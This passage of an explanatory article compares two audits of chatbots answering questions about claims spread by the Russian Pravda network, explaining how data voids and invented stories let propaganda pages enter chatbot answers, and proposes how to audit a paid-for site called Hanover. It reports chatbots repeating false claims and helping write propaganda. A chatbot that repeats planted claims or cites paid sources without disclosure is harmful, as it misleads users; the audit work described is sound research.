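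Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues soon got a very different result when they tested four chatbots for a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, also published in 2025. Only 5% of the answers repeated false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda websites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They attributed these references to data voids, meaning that chatbots used Pravda websites when a search returned little else.

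### Why the two audits disagree

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, some broad and some very specific |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked or referred to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

NewsGuard picked 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. The first was a neutral question, the second assumed the claim was true, and the third asked for help spreading it, for instance by writing an article. These prompts tested the chatbots under difficult conditions. A chatbot could also write the article without having found a Pravda page, so those requests did not test retrieval alone.

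Alyukov and colleagues reused some of NewsGuard's examples and added their own questions. These covered both widely discussed claims, such as the supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and obscure ones, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. They reasoned that if the network had shaped the models, its influence should appear on broad questions as well as narrow ones. Instead, they found references to Pravda mostly on subjects that established news outlets had barely covered.

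The choice of questions alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose chatbots repeat a false claim in 50% of answers when reliable pages are scarce and in 2% when they are plentiful. If 65% of an auditor's questions are on poorly covered claims, the overall rate is 33% (0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 2%). If only 6% of another auditor's questions are, the rate is 5%, and both auditors could be right about the same chatbots. The real studies also used different chatbots and may have classified cautious answers differently, so the mix of questions is probably not the whole explanation.

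The gap is also much smaller for links than for false claims. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (about 12%) linked to Pravda articles, compared with 8% in the later study. Many of the answers NewsGuard counted as repeating a false claim therefore had no visible connection to the network. The chatbots could have taken the claim from Russian state media, training data or the wording of the question, so the 33% figure doesn't measure how often Pravda caused the failure.

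Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation, because propagandists can create a void by inventing a story. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot who never existed. Russian state media claimed that he was killed in a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Nobody else had any reason to write about him, so a search for his name would at first have found only the propagandists' claims.

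The best response depends on which explanation matters more. If voids are the main problem, fact-checkers can do a lot by publishing one clear page about each new claim, and chatbots can warn users when they find few reliable sources. If the volume of articles also influences answers on well-covered subjects, search companies would need to identify and block whole networks. The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues favours voids as the main problem with Pravda, at least for the four chatbots they tested.

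That explanation fits Hanover less well. Perplexity relied on Hanover for a question about a well-known slogan, even though several other publishers already had pages about the slogan. Competition from established publishers evidently doesn't always keep a new site out of a chatbot's answers. Pravda's pages also carry claims that editors and search companies have good reason to reject, whereas Hanover mostly offers figures with named sources, which may be harder for a ranking system to distinguish from ordinary research.

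For the same reason, the Pravda audits would be a poor model for testing Hanover's influence. An auditor who counts false claims would find no error in the answer that no court has convicted anyone of war crimes in Gaza, even though it omits the findings of the UN commission and human rights groups. A suitable audit would take its questions from real users rather than from Hanover's headlines. It would check whether each answer includes the main evidence on both sides and, if the answer cites Hanover, whether it mentions that the Israeli government paid for the report.
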